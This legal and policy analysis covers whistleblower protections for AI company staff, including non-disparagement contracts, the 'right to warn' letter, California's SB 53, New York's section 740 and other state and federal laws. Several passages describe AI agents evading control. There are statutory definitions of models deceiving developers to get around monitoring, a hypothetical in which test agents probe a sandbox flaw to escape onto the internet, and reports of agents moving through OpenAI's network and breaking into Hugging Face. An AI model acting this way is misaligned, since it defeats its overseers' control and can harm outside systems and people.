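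Former staff soon made use of the change. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told a reporter that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Under the old agreement, a signatory could have lost their equity for a remark like that, even though it contains nothing a competitor could use.

### The complaint to the SEC

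In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements. According to their letter, which the Washington Post published, the agreements:

- barred criticism without an exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC;
- required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to federal authorities;
- kept the agreements themselves confidential;
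- made employees give up the financial awards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

They asked the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's agreements with staff and investors, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell current and former employees about their rights. They relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which protects only reports to the agency, so granting their requests would not have freed staff to warn anyone else about a dangerous model. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

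No penalty or settlement over the complaint has become public. The SEC rarely confirms that it is investigating a company, so this does not show that the agency found nothing wrong. The complaint did have an effect in Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley, who received a copy, wrote to Altman that August about the agreements and introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following May.

### The "right to warn" letter

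The open letter of June 4, 2024, asked companies to commit to much more than the law required. Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Former employees Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed by name, while four current and two other former employees signed anonymously. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had previously worked at Anthropic. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

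No current OpenAI employee signed by name, and nobody signed as a current employee of Anthropic, Meta or xAI. Nanda, the only person who put his name to criticism of his current employer's industry, said he had nothing in particular to warn about. Thirteen people are too few to show what most AI employees thought, but the anonymous signatures suggest that some staff feared being identified.

Kevin Roose of the New York Times, quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, reported that some signatories also accused OpenAI of putting profit and growth first and of using hardball tactics to stop workers from voicing concerns.

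The letter asked every company developing advanced AI to make four commitments. The first was not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits. The second was to give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. The third was to support a culture of open criticism, in which employees could also raise concerns with the public as long as they protected trade secrets.

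The fourth commitment was not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that people should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily and should first try an adequate anonymous process once one existed. They argued that employees should remain free to go to the public until then.

OpenAI said it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its existing anonymous hotline, but it did not accept the four commitments as written. Google declined to comment.

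### Secrets and trust

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly objected to the letter. He supported some kind of whistleblower protection, but thought that releasing confidential information from a leading AI company could be dangerous. He also thought the letter's proposals would let safety staff decide for themselves when to release it. He warned that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they expected those researchers to denounce a launch afterward.

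The worry about secrets applies mainly to the fourth commitment. A former employee can state that a company skipped a test it had promised to run without explaining how to build the model. But some warnings are hard to support without dangerous detail. An engineer who wants to prove that a model gives real help with a pathogen might have to publish some of that help. A confidential report to a regulator avoids this, which is one reason the signatories accepted that employees should try other routes first. The letter left open who would decide whether those routes had failed. A company that adopted the commitment would need to settle this in advance, for example by setting a deadline for a reply.

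Achiam's point about trust is harder to answer, because managers can leave someone out of a meeting without breaking any rule. If they did so routinely, safety staff would be freer to speak but would know less about what the company was doing. However, contracts and loyalty have not prevented leaks at OpenAI either, as people familiar with its handling of the German wiki incident talked to Reuters in 2026. Product teams are unlikely to trust colleagues more when the only outlet for a serious concern is an anonymous call to a journalist. A ban on public criticism also covers far more than what people learn in sensitive meetings, since it applies equally to someone who read about a launch in the news and thought it reckless.

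### Which commitments companies have adopted

Companies have mostly acted on the first commitment. Anthropic, too, had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 a co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that the company had never tied them to vested equity, had dropped them from its standard severance agreements and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. That October, Anthropic went further in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, by promising that any non-disparagement clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns publicly and to disclose that the clause existed.

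| Commitment in the letter | What companies have done |
|---|---|
| No ban on criticism over risk, and no use of vested equity to punish it | OpenAI dropped the ban from its standard exit papers and promised not to cancel vested units; Anthropic exempted safety concerns; Google ended the ban after employment, but only in new contracts |
| A verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | Partly adopted: companies run anonymous internal channels, and SB 53 now requires them of large developers |
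| Freedom to raise concerns publicly while protecting trade secrets | Anthropic's promise comes closest; OpenAI has endorsed open debate in general terms |
| No retaliation for revealing confidential information after other routes fail | No frontier developer is known to have promised this |

Most of these promises are voluntary policies that a company can revise. An employee can rely more safely on a promise that also appears in a signed contract.

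### The contracts at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori worked at Google DeepMind in London on using AI to make electricity grids more efficient. She objected to Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government and to an agreement, announced in April 2026, that let the Pentagon use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. After failing to persuade executives, she resigned on October 20 and criticised the company publicly, despite having signed a lifetime non-disparagement agreement. Liguori had been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but "being sued by Google is different", she said in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

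The next day the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch wrote on X that their contracts made staff afraid to discuss AI safety and military uses. Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026) reproduces the post. Other employees in Britain checked their contracts and found similar clauses. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), dozens joined an internal discussion, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. The Washington Post reported the dispute on November 3, after reviewing one contract and interviewing two current employees.

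The clause bars staff from publicly criticising Google while they work there and for the rest of their lives. People signed it at a different stage from OpenAI's. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many of the DeepMind staff agreed to it as a condition of getting the job. They were not facing a deadline with their savings at stake, and there is no report that Google threatened their vested equity. But a new recruit has little reason to study a clause about leaving, and cannot know what they may want to criticise years later.

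In response, a Google executive told staff that the company does not enforce the restriction against former employees, and a spokesperson said that Google had recently changed its contracts for new employees. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* describes this change as removing the agreement from new contracts. According to Radar Digital, Google removed only the part that extended the ban beyond employment, so new staff would still have to avoid public criticism while they work there. Google also said that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and that staff could raise concerns internally.

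The employees want Google to delete the language from contracts already signed. They argue that an executive's assurance leaves them uncertain about what they can say, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026).

They have a good case. An assurance about what a company does today may not bind its future managers, and a worried former employee might have to pay a lawyer to argue that it does. If Google does not intend to enforce the clause against former employees, it would lose little by signing a release. One employee told the Post that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". That may be unfair to whoever drafted it, since companies often reuse standard contracts without much thought, but a reused clause can intimidate people just as much.

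In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 already voids any part of the clause that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Such disclosures can concern danger to anyone's health or safety, even where nobody has broken a law. This protection is broader than what most American employees of private AI companies had before 2025. But a worker who goes to the press is usually protected only if they first raised the matter with the employer or an official regulator, or had good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Going public must also be reasonable in the circumstances.

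For any other criticism, the clause may still be valid. Liguori's objections show how hard it can be to tell which criticism is protected. An argument that Google's technology endangers civilians might qualify as a report of danger, while an argument that an AI company should not work with armies at all probably would not. An interview could easily contain both. Liguori took the risk and Google backed down, but a more cautious employee would probably have said nothing.

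### How to check a contract

The terms that stop someone from criticizing a company may be spread over several documents. At OpenAI, the ban on criticism was in the exit agreement, the deadline was in a letter, and the power over equity was in the incorporation papers of another company. The penalty for breaching a "non-disparagement" clause may not be in the clause itself, so a reviewer should collect the offer letter, the confidentiality agreement, the equity plan and award papers, the staff handbook and any separation agreement.

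The table shows how the law usually applies to employees in California, where several leading developers are based. How it applies to a particular person can depend on their job, when they signed their contract and what they want to report.

| Clause | Usual legal position | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on reporting suspected lawbreaking to a government agency, or a duty to tell the company first | Generally void; breaches Rule 21F-17 if it impedes a report to the SEC | Delete it, and state that employees need neither permission nor notice |
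| Waiver of government whistleblower awards | The SEC treats it as a breach of the same rule | Delete it |
| Ban, in an exit agreement, on discussing unlawful acts in the workplace | Unlawful in California | Add the exception that state law requires |
| Ban on revealing trade secrets, such as model weights or source code | Lawful, subject to the federal immunity for confidential reports of lawbreaking | Keep it, and include notice of the immunity |
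| Ban on revealing anything the company has not published | Often too broad to enforce in full | Define what is confidential, and exempt reports of danger |
| Ban on criticism, in return for extra severance pay | Often lawful, outside the subjects that statutes protect | Exempt criticism about risk, and set an end date |
| Loss of vested equity, or exclusion from share sales, for refusing to sign or for criticising | Open to challenge; depends on the equity plan and on wage law | Delete it from the equity papers as well as the exit agreement |
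| Ban on revealing that the agreement exists | Depends on the subject; cannot lawfully hide the agreement from the SEC | Delete it |

The federal trade-secret statute gives employers a reason to include the notice in the fourth row. If an employee's contract neither contains the notice nor refers to a policy that does, the company cannot recover extra damages or lawyers' fees from that employee in a trade-secret lawsuit.

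Federal labour law also gives staff who are not supervisors some protection, including the right to discuss pay and working conditions with each other. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering these staff a severance agreement that makes them give up such rights. The Board's general counsel withdrew a broad interpretation of that ruling in 2025, so it is not reliable protection for a senior AI researcher, particularly one who manages a team.

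Many contracts include a general sentence stating that nothing in them limits rights protected by law. This can help persuade a court to uphold a clause, but it is of little help to a reader who does not know which rights those are. An engineer would understand a specific exception much better, such as "You may tell any government agency about a danger to the public, without telling us, even if no one has broken a law." A separate sentence could allow former employees to discuss risks publicly as long as they do not reveal trade secrets.

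A contract clause can change what people do even if courts would not enforce it. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), by Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara, used survey data on about 11,500 American workers to study non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a competitor. Workers with these clauses moved to competitors less often, even in states whose courts would not enforce the clauses. Workers' beliefs about whether their employer would sue helped predict what they did. The study compared workers who had signed with workers who had not, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap. Changing jobs also differs from criticising an employer, but a former AI employee deciding whether to give an interview similarly has to weigh the risk of being sued, in their case by a much richer company.

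A company that finds a void or abandoned clause should write to everyone who signed it, including former employees, and release them from it in a document the company signs. The release should cover the equity plan and any secrecy clause, and state that the company will not use its discretion over share sales to punish criticism. An employee who has only a spoken assurance can ask for the same document. If the company refuses, the employee should treat the clause as a legal risk and see a lawyer before speaking publicly.

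Deleting these clauses helps former employees more than current ones. Someone who has left mainly risks a lawsuit or the loss of equity, and a signed release from the clause can remove both risks. A current employee can also lose their job. Under at-will employment, the company can usually dismiss them for criticising it even without such a clause, unless a statute protects what they said.

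## Reporting a dangerous model under state law

SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is the statute most likely to protect someone who still works at a large AI developer in California and warns about a dangerous model. Most of it covers what companies must publish. The whistleblower rules are in a separate chapter of the Labor Code, sections 1107 to 1107.2. Published summaries of that chapter disagree about whom it protects and when, but the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), resolves most of the disagreements.

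### What every employee gets

SB 53 indirectly helps every employee by giving companies new legal duties, because employees can report breaches of those duties under Labor Code 1102.5. A large frontier developer, meaning one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If managers skip a test promised in the framework, any employee who finds out can report a breach of state law.

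Employees can also report that a company:

- released a new frontier model without the required transparency report;
- made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith;
- failed to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days;
- failed to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours when an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

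Only covered employees, whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can report a catastrophic danger when nobody has broken a law.

| Protection | Every employee | Covered employees |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a breach of SB 53 or another law | Yes, under section 1102.5 | Yes |
| Reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law | No | Yes, under section 1107.1 |
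| Notice of rights under SB 53 | Not required | Required |
| Anonymous internal channel with monthly updates | Only if the company opens it to them | Required at large frontier developers |
| Heavier burden of proof on the employer | Yes | Yes |
| Place in the attorney general's annual report | Not required | Required |

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* and Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* describe this division correctly. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the law protects only employees in narrow safety roles. That is true for warnings about danger, but not for reports that a company broke the law. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* overstates the notice requirement by telling employers to send notices to all employees. The statute requires notices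 only for covered employees, though a company may inform everyone.

The Public Press also reported that the law mostly protects people only after harm has occurred. This seems to confuse the definition of a critical safety incident with that of a catastrophic risk. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, but that list determines what a company must report and which jobs make someone a covered employee. It does not limit what a covered employee may report. Section 1107.1 protects warnings of a danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk", and a risk exists before anyone is hurt.

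### Who is a covered employee

The Labor Code lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death, injury or property damage;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- a company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

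The employee's job has to involve the *risk* of such an incident, so nothing on the list needs to have happened yet.

Staff who test models for dangerous abilities clearly qualify. LawAI points out that the definition could also cover anyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of weights. A narrower reading might cover only the safety team, or only its members who handle catastrophic risk. The text partly supports the broad reading, since the Legislature told courts to construe the act liberally. That reading would probably cover on-call responders like those at OpenAI who saw agents moving through the company's network in June 2026. Someone who maintains an ordinary software store that the agents exploit would have a weaker claim to coverage.

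The definition doesn't mention former employees or contractors. Some contractors may count as employees under California's broad tests for employment, especially if they work full-time for one company, but they would probably have to establish that in court before the law protected them.

### How much danger is enough

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" as a result of a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

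- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes information that is already public in a similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused by a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

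The law does not require proof of how much damage a safety problem would cause, although Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove it. An employee who reasonably believed in the danger is still protected if it turns out to be smaller. But the employee needs some basis for believing that the harm could reach the threshold, and safety staff seldom estimate casualties. LawAI notes that a danger to 49 people would not qualify, and expects the uncertainty to discourage people from reporting.

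Some much larger dangers would not qualify either. A model could kill hundreds of people in unrelated accidents over several years without any single incident reaching the threshold. The second route also excludes cyberattacks that a person directs, however destructive they are.

The law may not protect an employee who reports a risk of purely financial damage. Property damage of $2 billion is enough for a catastrophic risk, but the employee must also believe there is a danger to "public health or safety". An employee could argue that the Legislature would not have included property damage in the definition if it could never be enough by itself. An employer could answer that the two requirements are separate. A careful employee would therefore explain in the report how the financial damage might hurt people, for example by disabling a hospital or a water system.

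The exclusion for federal activity is wider than it may look. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) gives the example of nuclear tests in Nevada, which were lawful but still damaged people's health. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The secrecy terms of such a contract could override the state protection for an engineer on a military project.

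### Where the report can go

Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee's report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee does not have to tell the company first.

Luskin questions whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. This should make little practical difference, because the federal attorney general is a federal authority and the act elsewhere gives California's attorney general the job of reviewing these reports. It is less clear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority", a term the act does not define.

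The Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, is not on the list. It is a government agency, so section 1102.5 covers an employee who reports a breach of law to it, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law. Journalists, outside researchers and the public are not on the list either, even if the danger is imminent.

Covered employees may use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. The office must keep a caller's identity confidential during its initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), so LawAI's criticism that the external channels lack any confidentiality requirement is not quite right about the hotline. The act also exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, though the attorney general may share them with the governor, the Legislature,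 federal officials or other state agencies.

Ganz and Koch cite a survey of staff at frontier developers in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not give the number of respondents, and Koch's own organisation, which supports AI whistleblowers, ran the survey. Ganz and Koch also report that the attorney general's office was planning to hire an AI expert.

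### The internal channel and the notice

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting dangers and breaches anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

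To send monthly updates to an anonymous whistleblower, a company needs a two-way messaging channel that hides the whistleblower's identity. The act does not specify such a channel or who should run it. A company could have it run by its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company. LawAI warns that companies can probably identify who sent many of the reports, especially if only a few people are allowed to use the channel, and that the act does not expressly forbid them to try.

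An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause for that belief to be protected from retaliation. An employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company fired them.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must also tell covered employees about their rights. It can post a notice in the workplace, give an equivalent notice to new covered employees, and periodically send one to covered employees who work remotely. Or it can send all covered employees a written notice at least once a year and have them acknowledge it.

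A company that chooses the second method has to decide which employees it considers covered. An employee who has acknowledged such a notice should keep a copy, since it would be useful evidence if the company later denied that they were covered. An employee who never received a notice may still be covered, because the definition depends on the person's job.

### What happens after retaliation

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue and ask the court for a quick order, such as one that temporarily stops a dismissal. The employee must show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would make other covered employees afraid to speak up. An appeal does not suspend the order. If the employee wins the case, the court may make the company pay the employee's lawyers.

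Luskin objects that the chapter does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and that it allows companies to send disputes to private arbitration. But the act preserves remedies under other California laws, so this omission does not rule out compensation.

LawAI notes that SB 53 left the state's maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation. The $1 million penalty often cited in summaries of SB 53 applies to other breaches, such as failing to publish a required document or follow the framework. A large developer could face a fine 100 times higher for violating its framework than for firing an employee who reported the violation.

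From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed, using only anonymous, combined information. These summaries will provide the first official figures on how people use the chapter. The figures need not include other employees' reports about breaches of law, and they will miss complaints made only within the company, so a low number would be weak evidence that staff have few concerns.

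### What the Legislature cut

In 2024 the Legislature passed SB 1047, a broader bill by Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the Public Press, SB 1047 would have protected employees, contractors, advisers and board members who reported any risk of serious harm. Early drafts of SB 53 also covered contractors and board members, but amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025, limited the right to report dangers to employees in safety roles.

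The Assembly committee lists removing contractors among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Other amendments limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause harm, exempted lawful federal activity, dropped a requirement for independent audits, and cut the maximum penalty for companies from $10 million to $1 million. Wiener's office would not tell the Public Press which organisations took part in the negotiations.

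Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. Gandhi told the newspaper that if the protections covered too many people, more of them might use the law unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took the protection of trade secrets seriously. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to any special whistleblower rules for AI. In a joint letter that the committee quotes, they argued that it is clearer whether something is illegal than whether it is dangerous, because researchers may disagree about danger.

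The letter's point about disagreement is reasonable, but it also claims that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report dangers to public health or safety. That act covers fraud and breaches of securities rules, so it did not fill the gap in protection for people who report such dangers. The threshold of more than 50 people is also unclear, because before an accident it is no easier to tell whether a model might kill 51 people than whether it might kill one.

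Critics of the cuts point to the work outsiders do. LawAI notes that developers often use contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses and to run safety evaluations. Ganz and Koch add that a company can use a non-disclosure agreement to stop an outside evaluator from reporting a catastrophic risk to a regulator. Contractors and outside evaluators may see the same test results as covered employees without having any of the same rights.

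The critics have the better argument on contractors. SB 53 protects only confidential reports to a few recipients, so extending it to contractors would not have let them publish trade secrets. More people could have sued, which is a real drawback, but the Legislature could have limited the additional lawsuits by covering only contractors who do the same safety work as covered employees.

### An engineer who expects an escape

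Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer in San Francisco maintains the isolated environments where the company tests AI agents. In December 2026 the engineer finds a flaw that would let agents reach the internet, and logs of agents probing that flaw. The tests reward agents for breaking into software. The engineer believes that escaped agents could shut down hospital networks in several cities at once and seriously injure hundreds of patients. Managers refuse to pause the tests. The engineer calls the attorney general's hotline, and the company fires them.

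Section 1107.1 probably protects the engineer, because keeping agents under control involves managing the risk of a critical safety incident. An escape would fall into the category of models evading their developer's control. It might also count as a cyberattack without meaningful oversight, although the company could argue that staff were supervising the test. Because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company would have difficulty arguing that an escape was unforeseeable.

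The scale of the harm would be harder to establish. The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can escape and attack real systems, but not that they would injure more than 50 people. The engineer would need other grounds, such as tests in which the agents disabled similar hospital software. Writing down these grounds before making the report would help.

Small changes to the facts can remove the protection. Each row below changes one thing and assumes that the company has broken no law.

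| Change to the case | Does section 1107.1 protect the warning? |
|---|---|
| The engineer works on a shopping app and saw the logs by chance | Probably not, because the job does not involve the risk of critical safety incidents |
| A self-employed tester found the flaw | No, unless a court decides that the tester is legally an employee |
| The attack would seriously injure about 30 people | No, the harm is below the threshold |
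| The attack would destroy $2 billion of data and hurt nobody | Unclear, because there may be no danger to public health or safety |
| Agents would injure 200 people in separate attacks over a year | Probably not, unless one attack reaches the threshold |
| The engineer tells only a supervisor | Yes |
| The engineer tells the Office of Emergency Services | No |
| The engineer tells a member of Congress | Unclear |
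| The engineer warns a private hospital that the agents might attack | No |
| The engineer tells a journalist | No |

The hospital could do the most to protect its patients because it can disconnect vulnerable systems, but the engineer has no protection for warning it directly. Under SB 53, it is safer for the engineer to tell the attorney general or a federal authority and ask them to warn the hospital.

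Some of these cases have a different outcome if the company has also broken the law. Suppose its framework promises to stop any test when staff find a way out of isolation. Managers who continued the test would breach the framework, and the engineer on the shopping app could report this to the attorney general under section 1102.5. So could the engineer who expects only 30 injuries, and either could go to the Office of Emergency Services. A covered employee who reasonably believes that both a danger and a breach exist should report both, because the claim based on the breach may survive even if a court finds the danger too small.

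Even if AI agents escaped, employees might have no violation to report. If the agents broke into an outside company and damaged only its computers, the developer might have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state. The duty would apply if the agents had deceived the developer to get around its controls and this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Otherwise, an employee outside the safety team would have to identify a different law the company had broken.

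### The computing threshold

The whistleblower chapter applies only to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or have started training one that they intend to take past that amount. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

In December 2026 Anthropic stated, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that it had used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Most of Anthropic's safety staff may still be protected, because a single model above that threshold is enough to make the company a frontier developer. The statement covers only most of the models released that year, so another model, released or not, may have crossed the threshold.

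Once a company qualifies, the Labor Code protects warnings about any of its foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on broad data, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. If the engineer's agents ran on a model trained with 10^25 operations, at a company that had once trained a larger one, the analysis of the danger would be the same.

If most new models fall below the threshold, other employees would lose more protection than covered employees. SB 53 requires transparency reports and incident reports only for frontier models, which are the ones above the threshold. For smaller models, it merely encourages companies to report incidents, so staff would usually have no breach of SB 53 to report if their company stayed silent about one. The general protection for all employees would therefore cover less of what companies do, while the special protection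 for covered employees would stay the same.

If a company has never trained or started training a model above the threshold, its staff have no rights under the chapter, however capable its models are. Employees may not know whether their company qualifies. The act protects reasonable mistakes about what a report reveals, but not mistakes about whether the employer is a frontier developer. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. Anthropic had described itself as one in its letter supporting the bill, but that does not establish how much computing power it used. An SB 53 notice on the office wall would be a more useful sign, because only frontier developers have to post one.

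The trade groups warned the committee about small companies that build powerful models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Legislature deferred the problem. By January 1, 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the Legislature can change them. Lawmakers could avoid part of the problem in the whistleblower chapter by protecting warnings of serious danger at any company that develops general-purpose models.

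### New York's broader standard

New York's Labor Law 740, set out in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, does not mention AI, but it protects an employee who reasonably believes that an employer's activity, policy or practice breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law sets no minimum number of victims and no computing threshold. It applies regardless of the employee's job and also covers former employees and individual contractors with no employees of their own.

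Legislators added the "or" in 2021. The earlier wording, which appears in Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*, generally required a breach of law that also created the danger. A court decision on the New York State Unified Court System's website explains that judges routinely dismissed cases in which the breach did not endanger public health. The amendment was mainly meant to help people who reported breaches of that kind, such as tax evasion, but it also protects people who warn about dangers that break no law.

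If the engineer worked in New York, several of the cases that fail in California would succeed. The colleague on the shopping app and the self-employed tester could both report the danger, and an attack that would injure 30 people could easily qualify. The law expressly permits reports to members of Congress, state legislators, courts, police and any federal, state or local agency. It also protects someone who only threatens to report, or who refuses to take part in the dangerous activity. It would still not protect someone who warned a private hospital or a journalist.

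New York is stricter about whom the employee tells first. Before going to a public body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. The employee can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that the supervisor would destroy or hide evidence, or already knows and will not act. They can also skip it if a child is in danger or if telling the supervisor would risk physical harm. The engineer in the example has already told managers, who refused to stop the tests, but a New York employee who called the state before telling anyone at work might lose the protection.

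Employees have two years to sue under Section 740 and can ask for a jury trial. A court can order reinstatement, lost pay, lawyers' fees and a penalty of up to $10,000, plus punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful, malicious or wanton. It can also make the employee pay the employer's legal costs if the case had no basis in law or fact. Unlike SB 53, Section 740 does not require an employer to present "clear and convincing evidence" of an independent reason for its action.

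A new law would do best to follow New York's section 740 on who may report and what counts as a danger, and California's SB 53 on anonymous channels and the employer's burden of proof. An engineer in San Francisco usually cannot rely on section 740, because it mainly protects people who work in New York.

### What the RAISE Act leaves out

New York's counterpart to SB 53 is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version legislators passed in 2025 included protections for employees and contractors, with a penalty of $10,000 per violation, according to the California committee. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, omits them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the act's effective date as January 1, 2027.

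The omission matters less than it would have in California, because section 740 already protects warnings of danger. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves rights under other laws intact. From January, large frontier developers in New York must follow a published safety framework, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An employee who reports a breach of these new duties can rely on section 740. The RAISE Act does not let private individuals sue over the breach itself, but this does not prevent an employee from claiming retaliation.

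New York lost some safeguards by dropping the special provisions, because the RAISE Act does not require frontier developers to set up an anonymous channel or send monthly updates. Section 740 requires every employer to post a notice of the law's protections, but an AI researcher may not learn from a general employment notice that a test result could count as a danger to the public.

### Connecticut and Illinois

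Connecticut's protections took effect on October 1, 2026, as part of the General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). They use California's definition of a covered employee and its threshold for catastrophic risk, but omit its category for models that evade human control. The engineer would therefore have to show that the expected attack fits another category.

Connecticut also defines a cyberattack more narrowly. An agent must both gain unauthorised access and impair data, a program or a system. Shutting down hospital networks would qualify, but secretly copying patients' records would not, unless it counted as theft or another listed crime.

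Read literally, the section on retaliation in Connecticut's AI law bars a developer from having a *rule, regulation, policy or contract* under which a supervisor or certain colleagues may retaliate. Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI legislation* describes the law as prohibiting retaliation against covered employees. However, a company that had no such rule but fired an engineer in retaliation could argue that it had not broken the section. Legislators probably did not intend this, and a court might reject the argument, but a drafter who copies the section should add a direct ban on retaliation.

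The section also does not list anyone outside the company who can receive a warning about danger. Only the attorney general can seek its penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, although employees keep any remedies they have under other laws. Large frontier developers have until January 1, 2027, to set up an anonymous internal channel, and they must provide "reasonable updates" instead of monthly ones.

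Illinois has passed an AI safety law whose whistleblower protections take effect on January 1, 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that the law will protect covered employees who report breaches of the act or a substantial public safety risk arising from catastrophic AI risk. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, it also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith reports that a company has broken the new law. Many of the companies' main duties, including the published framework and annual independent audits, begin only in 2028, so employees will have fewer breaches to report in the first year.

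## Extending protection through federal law

An engineer who warns of a dangerous model has different rights in San Francisco, New York and Seattle, but Congress could set minimum protections for all three. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on May 15, 2025, and two other Republicans and three Democrats co-sponsored it. Members of the House introduced a companion bill, H.R. 3460, which bans retaliation in the same words, according to the text at Congress.wiki.

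### What an employee could report

The bill protects reports about an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

An AI security vulnerability is any lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. A poorly protected server that holds a leading model's weights would qualify even if nobody had stolen them. A flaw that lets AI agents escape onto the internet would qualify only if it could also let someone acquire the technology, for example by letting outsiders copy the model.

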